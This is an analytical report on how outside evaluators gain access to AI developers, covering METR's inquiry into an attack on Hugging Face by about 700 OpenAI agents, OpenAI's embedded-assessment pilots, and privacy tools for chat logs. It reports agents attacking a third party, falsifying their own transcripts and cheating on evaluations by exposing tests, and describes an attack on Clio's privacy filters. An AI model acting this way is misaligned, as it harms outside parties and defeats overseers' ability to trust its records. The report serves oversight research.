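The most detailed evidence about access comes from an inquiry that ended seven weeks before the Anthropic arrangement began. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, investigating how its agents had behaved in the Hugging Face incident. They took no payment, but OpenAI let them use its GPT-5.6 Sol model for free to analyse the records. METR values that use at about $400,000.

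The team had much less access than an employee would. They could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for datasets instead. They could not question the prototype that had led the attack, although OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either, because it had deactivated and encrypted the model. The agreed dates ran from 26 June to 13 July, but the team saw only one transcript from before 7 July. The agreement also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its planned fixes were good enough. The team did talk to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

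OpenAI widened the data during the inquiry, so METR's account of each visit is the nearest thing to a comparison between levels of access.

| Visit | What the team had | What it could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts chosen by OpenAI and part of the agents' message board. Later, about 200 more transcripts and, late on the last day, the full board of 1.2 million entries | No confident conclusions, because it did not know how complete the data was |
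| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so transcripts and the full board, with more time and more chances to question staff | How the agents reasoned about ethics and what kinds of message they sent. The team was still very unsure how sophisticated their coordination was |
| 15–16 August | 1,196 transcripts found by a simple search, making about 1,300 in all | The order of events, how large groups of agents worked together, and that some agents had falsified parts of their own records |

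During the second visit, the team checked how much of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. It took 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. The transcripts were incomplete because they had come from a search for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses, which is a reasonable way to start an investigation.

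After the third visit, the same kind of check traced 99 of 100 messages to an agent or its script, and METR estimated that it had a little over 90% of the relevant activity. It could now report that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. At least 96 transcripts contained false entries, in which an agent had made one command appear in the record while running another. The ones METR found were small, obvious tests, but they mean that an evaluator with permission to read every record still has to check whether an agent has altered it.

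The 1,196 transcripts came from a search for the message board's name. Someone with an employee's access might have run that search on the first day. METR had already asked for broader data on 3 August, but OpenAI replied that a complete set would take substantial extra time to put together, and METR agreed to continue with what it had. OpenAI's own investigation was still under way, so an employee might also have struggled to get everything at once. Even so, an outsider who depends on requests can lose two weeks to a gap that an employee could have noticed quickly.

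More access would not have helped the investigators read all the material, and a company's entire archive would be even harder for three people to review. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and the three investigators handed most of the analysis to AI agents. OpenAI raised their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, which METR says helped a great deal. The agents made mistakes that the team sometimes took a while to notice, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR noticed no deliberate lies but was not confident that it would have caught one.

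### Would OpenAI's report have been enough?

According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), people thought one or two agents had carried out the attack until METR published its assessment with Redwood. OpenAI published its own report the same day, 26 August, and acknowledges that the assessment informed its analysis, so nobody knows what OpenAI would have reported or left out without it.

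Only an outsider could have provided some of the information. With only OpenAI's report, readers would have had to trust OpenAI that the records were complete. METR could add that the first set of records covered about 30% of the activity and the last over 90%, and that it had checked both figures by tracing messages. It could also list the questions that OpenAI had excluded from the investigation. METR still relied on OpenAI's word for some things, including that the transcripts were unredacted and that nothing critical was missing between 26 June and 6 July.

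Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels to describe this kind of confidence. At higher levels, auditors take less on trust from the company. They describe the first level as the best of current practice and recommend the second, which gives auditors more non-public information and a broader view of the company, as a near-term goal for leading developers. Only at the fourth could auditors rule out serious deception by the company, and nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the third or fourth. Giving auditors an employee's access would not let them rule out such deception, because a company determined to deceive them could also keep the evidence from many of its employees.

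METR admits it knew that a harsh report might deter OpenAI and other companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. An evaluator that can stay only as long as the developer allows will probably always feel some of this pressure, and working in the developer's office may well increase it.

We also can't tell from the inquiry how much of the improvement came from better access. Each return visit gave the team more data, but also more time, more conversations with staff and better search methods. METR discovered the falsified records by following up an earlier search for deception that had missed them, so the extra days may explain part of the improvement. Separating these effects would have required giving a second team only the original 80 transcripts for all six days and comparing the two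 reports, which nobody did. The traced messages are still good evidence that the first dataset was badly incomplete, but there is no comparable measure of what an employee's access would have added to the last one.

### What access changed in METR's other reviews

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. For the first review, in October 2025, METR (2025) received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 sabotaging work, and Anthropic shared the unredacted version.

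Because METR had access to the five hidden passages, it could tell the public whether Anthropic had a good reason to hide them, which readers of the public version could not judge for themselves. In the full review, METR (2026) found that four were labelled "intellectual property protection", although one of these was only commercially sensitive. Anthropic had removed the fifth for public safety, and METR suggested a more accurate label for it. METR judged that publishing any of the five would have disadvantaged Anthropic without helping the public much to understand the risk.

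METR was more critical in May 2026, when it found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of models automating AI research (METR 2026). Anthropic had surveyed people about how they used its models, and METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions. METR could draw on five redacted passages, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to an updated version of METR (2026). This access probably helped METR rule out that Anthropic had a better argument it hadn't published. But METR's criticism was mostly about the reasoning and the survey, and a careful outsider could have made much of the same criticism from a sufficiently detailed public report.

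In November 2026, METR published its findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its broadest conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. For this assessment, it could redact any non-public information, a much broader scope than the narrow categories it had described three weeks earlier.

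METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but can't weigh it for themselves. This is a serious limitation because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it, so another expert might have read it differently. Better access let METR learn more, but the public had to take more of the result on trust. The subject may explain some of the redactions, since competitors want to know how fast a company's research is moving.

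### The risk that evaluators leak

The main objection, raised in the previous section, is that each additional person with access is another possible source of a leak. Under that section's illustrative figures, adding six evaluators to a group of 50 would raise the yearly chance of a leak by about half a percentage point, and adding them to a group of 1,000 would raise it by less.

An evaluator may be riskier than an employee, which those sums don't take into account. An organisation that works with several developers is a more attractive target, because one successful intruder might reach material from all of them. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents in August and regarded both as near misses.

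In March, a METR researcher with no access to sensitive material put a web application on a personal cloud server. A flaw disabled the login, and an attacker stole a key to publicly available models. Over three weeks, the attacker used credits worth about $600,000. METR was slow to notice partly because its evaluations normally use so much computing that the attacker's usage looked like ordinary work.

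In May, METR learned that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get access to the most advanced models. Around the same time, it had accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases through a public website. The database should have held only results from non-sensitive models, but somebody had also put output from sensitive ones in it, despite METR's strict rules against this. This is the mislabelled-file problem described in the previous section. An independent researcher found the flaw and reported it. The attackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they got any non-public data.

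METR (2026) had described those rules in February. METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, gives each unreleased model an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers evaluating a model see what it writes. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. Logins require a security key, and most services also require an approved device. After the incidents, METR hired a security lead, separated its public websites from its internal systems and set up alerts for unusual use of keys. The rules appear to have contained the March theft, since the researcher whose server was attacked had no sensitive keys.

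Embedding offers another answer because it keeps the material off the evaluator's systems. If METR's staff read Anthropic's records on Anthropic's laptops, Anthropic can apply the same export limits and logging to them as to its own employees. For the most sensitive information, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing it on site to only part of the audit team under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise it. A summary would bring back Dr. Chen's difficulty, since whoever or whatever writes it decides what to leave out.

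None of these measures can prevent an evaluator from remembering a training method. The usual remedy is a contract, and Brundage and colleagues also want cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers. A developer already accepts a similar risk whenever a researcher leaves for a competitor, but it may be less willing to accept it from an evaluator who will soon visit that competitor.

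Evaluators also need to keep their tests secret. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that a test loses its value if the developer sees the questions in advance. Company laptops keep the developer's files safe, but an evaluator who writes a new test on one may be revealing it to the developer. Keeping the questions on a separate machine would avoid this, but the developer would then have to let that machine connect to its unreleased models.

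## The case for access limited to a task and a period

A developer is more likely to let an evaluator's machine connect to an unreleased model if it knows what the evaluator will do and when the connection will end. Scoped access settles both by limiting an outsider to named questions, materials and dates. Its supporters would first decide what the outsider needs to find out, then grant the least access that could answer the question. Someone testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon needs to query the model, perhaps with its safeguards removed, but does not need the training code. Someone asking whether training rewarded a model for cheating needs the training records and has little use for the code that runs the chatbot.

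Employee-like access also has limits, but they are set by the evaluator's role, and the evaluator can follow up anything they find within that role. An evaluator with scoped access has to ask for further access when a finding leads outside the agreed task or period.

### RUSI's map of access and risk

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security research institute, has tried to turn this idea into a procedure. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on three online workshops and consultations with individual experts, involving 39 people in all. Contributors included Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research. Google, which would have to grant some of this access, supported the project.

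Hurel and colleagues think developers hold back access because they worry about security, which leaves evaluators without the information they need to do useful work. Part of the problem is that the term "deep access" might mean reading a model's reasoning or downloading its weights. Hurel and colleagues use three broad terms: black-box access (sending queries and seeing the answers), grey-box access (a limited view of internal components, such as activations) and white-box access (the weights, architecture, training data and development records).

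Hurel and colleagues' access-risk matrix sets six kinds of access against seven kinds of risk. The kinds of access range from querying a model to using its internals, training data, evaluation data and computing infrastructure. The matrix gives indicative severity ratings for the 42 combinations. These ratings come from expert discussion, so they are closer to informed opinion than to measured rates of leaks. The risks also depend on how capable the attacker is.

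The framework then sets controls for each risk. Some are technical, such as a key that expires, while others are procedures or contract terms. Each control is the responsibility of the developer, the evaluator or both. The principles behind the controls include least privilege, collecting only necessary data, and "assume breach", which means designing a system as though an intruder were already inside.

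The matrix could improve negotiations even if the ratings are rough. A developer that refused a request would have to say which risk worried it, and the evaluator could offer a control for that risk. But the matrix covers only the dangers of granting access. Hurel and colleagues discuss the benefits separately, so a security team that consulted only the matrix would find no reason to grant access.

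### One request to read hidden reasoning

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often an unreleased model recognises that it is being tested. The evaluator plans to give it 500 coding tasks, five times each, and read its chain of thought. At 20,000 tokens an attempt, that makes 50 million tokens, or roughly 200 megabytes of text. The evaluator would only be querying the model, but the answers would include reasoning that ordinary users can't see.

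The table applies RUSI's seven categories of risk to this request. The assessments and controls are illustrative and are not RUSI's ratings.

| Risk | How it could arise here | How serious | A suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | The evaluator never holds the weights | Low | Keep the model on the developer's servers |
| Capability reconstruction | A rival trains its own model on the reasoning text | High for a leading model | Cap the total number of tokens |
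| Model manipulation | The evaluator can query the model but not change it | Low | Give the account no right to edit or retrain |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | The reasoning shows how the model decides what to refuse | Moderate | Restrict who reads those passages |
| Accidental exposure | Somebody saves transcripts in the wrong database | High | Keep them in one labelled store and delete them on a set date |
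| Credential compromise | An intruder steals the evaluator's key | Moderate | Tie the key to approved devices and limit its daily use |
| Access persistence | The key still works after the evaluation | Moderate | Make the key expire, then check that it has |

The developer might therefore grant a four-week key to one version of the model, with a cap of 60 million tokens to leave room for failed runs. Most of the remaining risk comes from the text the evaluator keeps, which is a good reason to put more effort into securing storage than the connection.

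In the March theft from METR, a limit of $1,000 a day on the stolen key would have kept the three-week loss to about $21,000 instead of $600,000. A limit on METR's whole account might have saved much less, because it would have had to allow for METR's own heavy use.

Limited access is harder to manage if the evaluator finds something unexpected. For example, the evaluator may suspect that the model recognises tests because it saw similar ones in training. Checking this would require training data, which is a different kind of access with its own seven risks, so the evaluator would have to make a second request. The arrangement's success may depend more on how quickly the developer answers that request than on how well it assessed the first one.

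### Tiers, clean rooms and limits

Companies face the same problem with their own auditors. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, consider how a developer could set up a team that checks its controls and reports directly to the board. They divide what auditors may need into four kinds:

- structural information, such as safety policies and organisation charts
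- procedural information, such as internal reports and the design of controls
- operational information, such as interviews and incident records
- technical information, such as logs, code and monitoring systems

Technical information gives the auditor better evidence but also increases the security risk. Gomez and colleagues list three ways to manage sensitive material: tiered access, clean rooms, and limits on time and rate.

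With tiers, a reviewer starts with the least sensitive material that might answer the question and moves up only if it doesn't. A company can also divide the tiers between people. Its own head of audit could read the most sensitive records while outside specialists handle the rest. Gomez and colleagues think this gives the company more flexibility, but the outsiders must then trust an employee about the records they can't see.

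A clean room is a physical room or virtual desktop where a reviewer can read files and run analyses but can take nothing out until somebody has checked it. It suits logs much better than an egress limit, because a person checking the reviewer's notes would probably notice a five-megabyte training log among them.

Clean rooms usually have session monitoring, in which software records the files a reviewer opens and the commands they run. This discourages copying and helps trace leaks. It also shows the developer what the reviewer suspects, so a company with something to hide would learn what to cover up. An independent custodian could keep the recordings and open them only after a suspected leak, but whoever checks the reviewer's notes on the way out would still learn a good deal about those suspicions.

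Time limits make stolen passwords less useful, but they also favour whichever side is harmed less by delay. The two weeks or so that METR's investigators waited for broader data in August would use up a third of a six-week assessment. An agreement could avoid this by pausing the time limit while a request is pending.

Rate limits make it harder to collect enough text to imitate a model, but they also make it harder to find rare faults. OpenAI first gave METR's investigators about 80 transcripts. If a fault appears in one transcript in a thousand, a random sample of that size has only an 8% chance of containing an example. A sample of 1,300 has a 73% chance, and it takes about 3,000 to reach 95%. The limit therefore has to suit the question, because a few dozen transcripts may be enough to see how a model reasons but almost useless for showing that it never does something.

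Results also go out of date. Gomez and colleagues expect findings about a model to lose their value quickly and findings about a company's governance to last longer. They cite an estimate that a major model is released roughly every 110 days, so a four-month assessment could easily finish after a newer model has replaced the one being assessed.

### How access to OpenAI's reasoning text widened

The history of access to the chain of thought gives some support to starting with narrow access and expanding it. When Apollo Research tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, it could not see the model's reasoning, so it asked the model to summarise its own thinking. OpenAI warned in the model's system card (its published safety report) that these summaries might not be faithful. This is a poor way to investigate deception, because the evidence comes from the model under investigation.

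OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reported that several organisations had received direct access to chains of thought, under security controls. According to OpenAI, this access let them identify scheming and deliberate underperformance that might not have been visible otherwise.

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol using the raw chain of thought and a second version of the model with its guardrails removed. METR meant to measure how long a software task the model could complete. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up, so the result depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

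So evaluators given access to study one question found the answer to another, which counts against the idea that scoped evaluators see only what they set out to find. But the June evaluation did not cover the prototype mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack in July, and METR had no way to track the tendency to cheat in OpenAI's internal work.

OpenAI also closely controlled what evaluators could publish. Under the contract terms it released in excerpts in 2025, evaluators needed written approval before publishing research. Confidential information included the output of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement itself. An evaluator bound by such a contract would have needed permission to tell readers what it had not been allowed to see. OpenAI's communications and legal teams still had to approve METR's June 2026 post.

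### The four pilots at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI set out four areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles include time to fix problems before findings are published. Delaying publication makes sense when a finding would help an attacker, but there is less reason to delay a finding that managers ignored a warning.

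OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced pilots with four organisations. Apollo Research and METR had already evaluated its models. The other two are Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that studies how models behave, and Goodfire, a startup that analyses what happens inside them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms, and Apollo and Transluce published their own accounts.

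| Assessor | Staff and length | Question | Permitted material | Publication, including about its own limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would detect it | At first, selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, records of training changes, monitoring systems and some researchers | Two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain its conditions and how they affected its conclusions |
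| Goodfire | A group of interpretability researchers | How to monitor, debug and align training runs | Model internals, which it analyses with its own software | Findings as the work progresses, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Two planned assessments, the first covering one training run | What misbehaviour OpenAI's tests and monitors missed in its largest reinforcement-learning run; later, how well the monitors work | For the first, relevant checkpoints, transcripts from training and testing, and monitoring records | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
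| Transluce | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with raw reasoning; selected tests; many past transcripts; safety-case documents | One report, with redactions and no results on internal-only models. Transluce will list what it requested and what OpenAI refused |

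Apollo and Transluce's right to describe their own limits is a substantial change from the 2025 contract. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls it an essential part of the agreement. Readers still can't learn what is in a file that OpenAI withheld, but they can learn that OpenAI withheld it and judge the conclusion accordingly.

Apollo will also have far more time than the August investigators. Six people working for four months comes to about 500 working days, compared with the 18 the earlier team spent at OpenAI's offices. Because the question mostly requires careful reading, the extra time may matter more than access to a few more systems.

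Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes tighter terms, under which OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. Transluce receives computing, equipment and workspace for the pilot, but no payment. It says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's and hopes to do a more complete assessment in early 2027.

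Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. It could find a serious fault in such a model and tell the committee, but the public report would cover only released models. The ban mainly limits who hears about the results. It does little to prevent theft, because Transluce's staff will have used the model and read its reasoning either way.

METR's first assessment is limited differently, by material, with the exact question left open. OpenAI chose the training run, but METR sets its own priorities within it and decides what to search for. This seems a promising compromise, provided OpenAI picked the run that matters.

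Goodfire's pilot is harder to treat as an outside check because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, which Anthropic already backs. Mowshowitz relays that Goodfire turned OpenAI down, but he thinks the pilot looks much like contract work. The pilot could still make OpenAI's models safer, but its published findings probably deserve less weight than an independent assessment.

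### Does this meet Altman's pledge?

Critics mainly complain that Sam Altman promised employee-like access in September and that none of the pilots provides it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, who said the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

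Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, and the company later fired him. He called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. Mowshowitz agrees that the pilots fall short of the promise but thinks they are worth having, because the partners are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily. He thinks the pilots plausibly satisfy the looser wording of the White House Accord, the commitment OpenAI cited.

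OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list and ask OpenAI to confirm what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims under review.

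The lack of standards is a fair reason to start carefully, though Anthropic faced the same lack a month earlier and gave METR broader access. Security justifies some of the restrictions better than others. A company's chat messages can contain training methods, passwords and private matters that have nothing to do with an assessment, so a security team could reasonably keep outsiders from browsing all of them, but it could still let the outsiders search selected channels.

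The approved list of contacts is harder to defend on these grounds, because an employee on the list can give away a training method just as easily as one who isn't. The list does prevent worried employees from speaking to an assessor without the company's knowledge, and those employees may know where the company's account is wrong.

Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. There is a reasonable case for this rule, since employees can be mistaken and a report should not rest on gossip. But the less an evaluator can search for itself, the more it depends on OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

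*Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 4 December 2026) reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. The limits might prevent Apollo from determining whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect them doing so. Researchers at Nightingale also doubted that Apollo could reach a definitive finding.

The claims Apollo is checking make this problem worse. One is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single clear example would refute this claim, but no selection of records could prove it, because an example might be in the records OpenAI left out. Apollo could properly conclude that it found no subversion in the material it examined, but a hurried reader may take that to mean there was none.

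### Can anyone name the important question in advance?

An evaluator can set out to test a specific claim and still want broad access to look for evidence against it. Apollo Research supports both. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's stated safety claims. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published a day earlier, argues that outsiders need access equivalent to an employee's.

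The disagreement over scoped access is therefore about whether someone can identify the important question, and the records relevant to it, before the work starts. This looks feasible for some risks, such as biological weapons, where evaluators have a fair idea of what they need to test whether a model helps with them. It is much less feasible for a fault nobody has seen before. In early July, few people would have thought to ask whether OpenAI's agents were using an internal server as a message board, and an access agreement limited to cheating on tests might well have left out that server's records.

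METR has employee-like access at Anthropic and is due to assess a single training run at OpenAI, which allows a partial comparison of the two kinds of access. But the companies, models and questions all differ, so a better report from one arrangement would be only weak evidence that its kind of access is better.

A proper test would use several past training runs or incidents whose faults the developer knows but has not made public. For each, the organisers would choose two similarly skilled teams that don't know the faults, and give them the same specific question and equal time, computing power and publication rights. One team, picked at random, would get the materials that seemed relevant and could ask for more. The other would get the access of an employee who assesses risks. The organisers would count the serious faults each team found and record how much sensitive material each could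 open, since broader access ought to justify its extra risk.

They would also log every request from the scoped team. If that team missed a fault because the developer refused a request or answered too late, a better appeals process might fix the problem without giving anyone an employee's access. If it missed the fault because it never thought to ask for a file that the other team found by searching or talking to colleagues, that would be strong evidence for employee-like access.

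## The case for keeping researchers out of users' conversations

An evaluator who can search a developer's systems will sooner or later come across users' conversations. The developer and the evaluator can negotiate access to weights and training logs, but a person who asked ChatGPT about a lump or a divorce has no say in what they agree. People who put privacy first therefore want researchers to learn how people use models without reading any individual's messages.

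The first objection is that users never agreed to be research subjects. OpenAI asks people not to enter sensitive information that they would not want anyone to review, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* has a similar warning. But a warning on a help page is much weaker than the consent a hospital would seek before a study, and opting out doesn't always keep a conversation out of research. According to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, the company may use conversations that its safety classifiers flag to advance its safety research. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) found in *Clio* that Anthropic's classifiers often wrongly flagged people who wanted help with a résumé or job application, perhaps because those documents contain so much personal information.

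Removing names from conversations protects users only partly. If a woman writes that she is the only midwife on a small island and has been drinking before her shifts, anyone who lives there would know who she is, even without her name.

A stored log can also reach people the user never dealt with. A court can demand it, and a bankrupt company can sell it. A thief can copy it quickly, because limits on outgoing data barely slow down text.

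### Who may read a conversation, and how long it lasts

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all let some people read conversations from personal accounts. Anthropic bars its employees from doing so by default, with exceptions. *How long do you store my data?* sets out Anthropic's retention periods.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may read | A limited number of authorised staff and contractors | Designated trust and safety staff; a few model-training staff if the user allows training | Trained reviewers, including contractors |
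| For what reason | Abuse or security incidents; support and troubleshooting; legal matters; improving models, unless the user opts out | Enforcing the usage policy; feedback the user chose to send; improving models, if the user allows it | Improving services; safety; breaches of Google's terms |
| Record or safeguard | A log of all access | No link to the user's ID when staff review chats for training | No link to the account when contractors see the chat |
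| Usual retention | Up to 30 days after the user deletes the chat | Up to 30 days after the user deletes the chat | 18 months, unless the user picks 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Longer retention | Chats already separated from the account; security or legal needs | 2 years for flagged chats and 7 for their safety scores; 5 years for feedback; up to 5 years for training data | Up to 3 years for chats a reviewer has read, even if the user deletes them |

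When a user turns off Google's Keep Activity setting, Google keeps new chats for 72 hours and doesn't use them to improve its models unless the user sends feedback. Human reviewers may still read the chats for safety.

OpenAI's access log should help it catch an employee who reads conversations out of curiosity. The log would help users more if they could see it, as some of Anthropic's business customers can see theirs. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a feed with an entry for every time an employee views a customer's content. Each entry gives the time, the message, the employee's team and one of two reasons, a safety review or an incident. Entries appear within two business days and do not name the employee. Personal accounts are not eligible, so someone who told Claude about a miscarriage could not use the feed to find out whether an employee had read the conversation.

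### How Clio summarises conversations

Anthropic built Clio so that its staff could see what people use Claude for without reading the conversations. In one of the public examples that Tamkin and colleagues trace through the system, a user asks how to reduce the load on a graphics chip while training a language model.

1. A small AI model reads the conversation and extracts features, such as its language, its length and a one-sentence summary of the request. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
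2. Software converts each summary into numbers that represent its meaning and groups summaries whose numbers are close together. The question about the chip joins other technical questions about language models.
3. Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of summaries from each remaining group and writes a title and description, again without private details. The title here is "Provide technical guidance on large language model development and implementation".
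5. Another model checks each description for private details, and Clio removes any group that fails.

Analysts see the groups that remain, arranged from broad subjects to narrow ones. In 2024 a run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 artificial conversations they had generated on known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct category out of 20, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set about harmful subjects. They attribute some of the drop to Claude's reluctance to write the test data, but a safety team most needs Clio to be accurate on these subjects.

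They then tested privacy on 5,000 real conversations. An AI model found details that could identify a person or a small group in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the one-sentence summaries and none of the final descriptions. The model was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples, so its result is good evidence, but not proof, that the final descriptions contained no private details.

In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside institutions design and run their own studies through the tool, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. Anthropic drew about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations each for Stanford and Oxford, and about 250,000 from its coding tool, Claude Code, for METR, all from personal accounts. That is far more than any embedded evaluator could read, so this kind of access may be more useful for questions about common behaviour, as well as more private.

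Clio's protections depend on AI models following instructions, and an attacker may be able to interfere with that. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tested this by running a local copy of Clio on invented medical conversations. They assumed an attacker who knew a person's age, gender and one symptom and could add conversations to the data. The attacker recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the targeted conversations and was almost never wrong when it reported one. The automated privacy check missed major leaks.

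Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access to the tool. In August 2026 it reported that outside testers had failed to re-identify anyone in its pilot data. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider that outside researchers, or people they know, could plant conversations. They also found that fewer conversations were vulnerable in a larger dataset, and accept that an attacker might need to plant millions of conversations in the real dataset. Their work shows that layers of filters can fail together, but not that any Claude user's conversation has leaked.

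### Differential privacy and what it costs

Differential privacy replaces such filters with a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn about a single conversation from the published results. It requires those results to be almost as likely whether or not that conversation was in the data. Programs achieve this by adding random noise to their counts.

Take a program *M* and two datasets, *x* and *x′*, that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. The program is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results *E*,

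Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *E*] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one conversation can change the probability of a result, and δ (delta) is a small amount by which the probability may exceed that limit. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, a result that had a 1% chance without your conversation can have at most a 2.7% chance with it. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise.

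*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applied this to chat logs at Google. It groups conversations with a noisy algorithm and skips groups whose noisy size is too small. An AI model chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model then writes each group's summary from the most common keywords, without seeing any conversation. An instruction hidden in a conversation could influence which keywords the first model chooses for it, but could not get its own text into the summary.

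Liu and colleagues compared the results with those of a simplified, non-private version of Clio on the same public conversations.

| Setting | ε for grouping | ε for keywords | Clio-style topics that Urania also found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | No limit | 90.7% |
| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 72.3% |
| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 46.1% |
| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 27.1% |
| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 7.8% |

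Urania produced about 3,700 groups at its loosest private setting and 300 at its strictest. The remaining summaries were not obviously worse. An AI judge preferred Urania's summaries to the non-private ones in 62% to 70% of comparisons, although both averaged under 1.4 out of 5 when it scored them separately.

The strictest setting is also weaker than "high privacy" suggests. The separate values of ε add up, and Urania adds 1 for measuring the groups and 1 for choosing the keyword list, for a total of 5. Since e⁵ is about 148, the guarantee allows one conversation to make a result up to 148 times more likely. At the loosest setting, the total is 17 and the limit is in the tens of millions, so the guarantee offers almost no protection. The real leakage is probably far smaller, and Urania resisted a simulated attack better than the simplified Clio did, but at these settings much of the confidence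 in its privacy has to come from such tests rather than the formula. The guarantee also covers one conversation at a time, so someone who discusses the same illness in 20 conversations gets less protection.

Google has since used Urania on real conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) studies what people ask Google's Nano Banana image tool to do, a sensitive subject because users upload photographs of themselves and their families. *SHIP* (2026) presents a newer differentially private method and compares it with Urania. In that comparison, Urania reports each attribute separately, so it can count medical questions and questions in Spanish, but not medical questions in Spanish.

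### A lawsuit and a bankruptcy

None of these methods protects the original logs, which a court can order a company to keep. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. The New York Times and other publishers had sued the company for copyright infringement. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended that September. In November, Wang ordered it to give the publishers 20 million consumer conversations.

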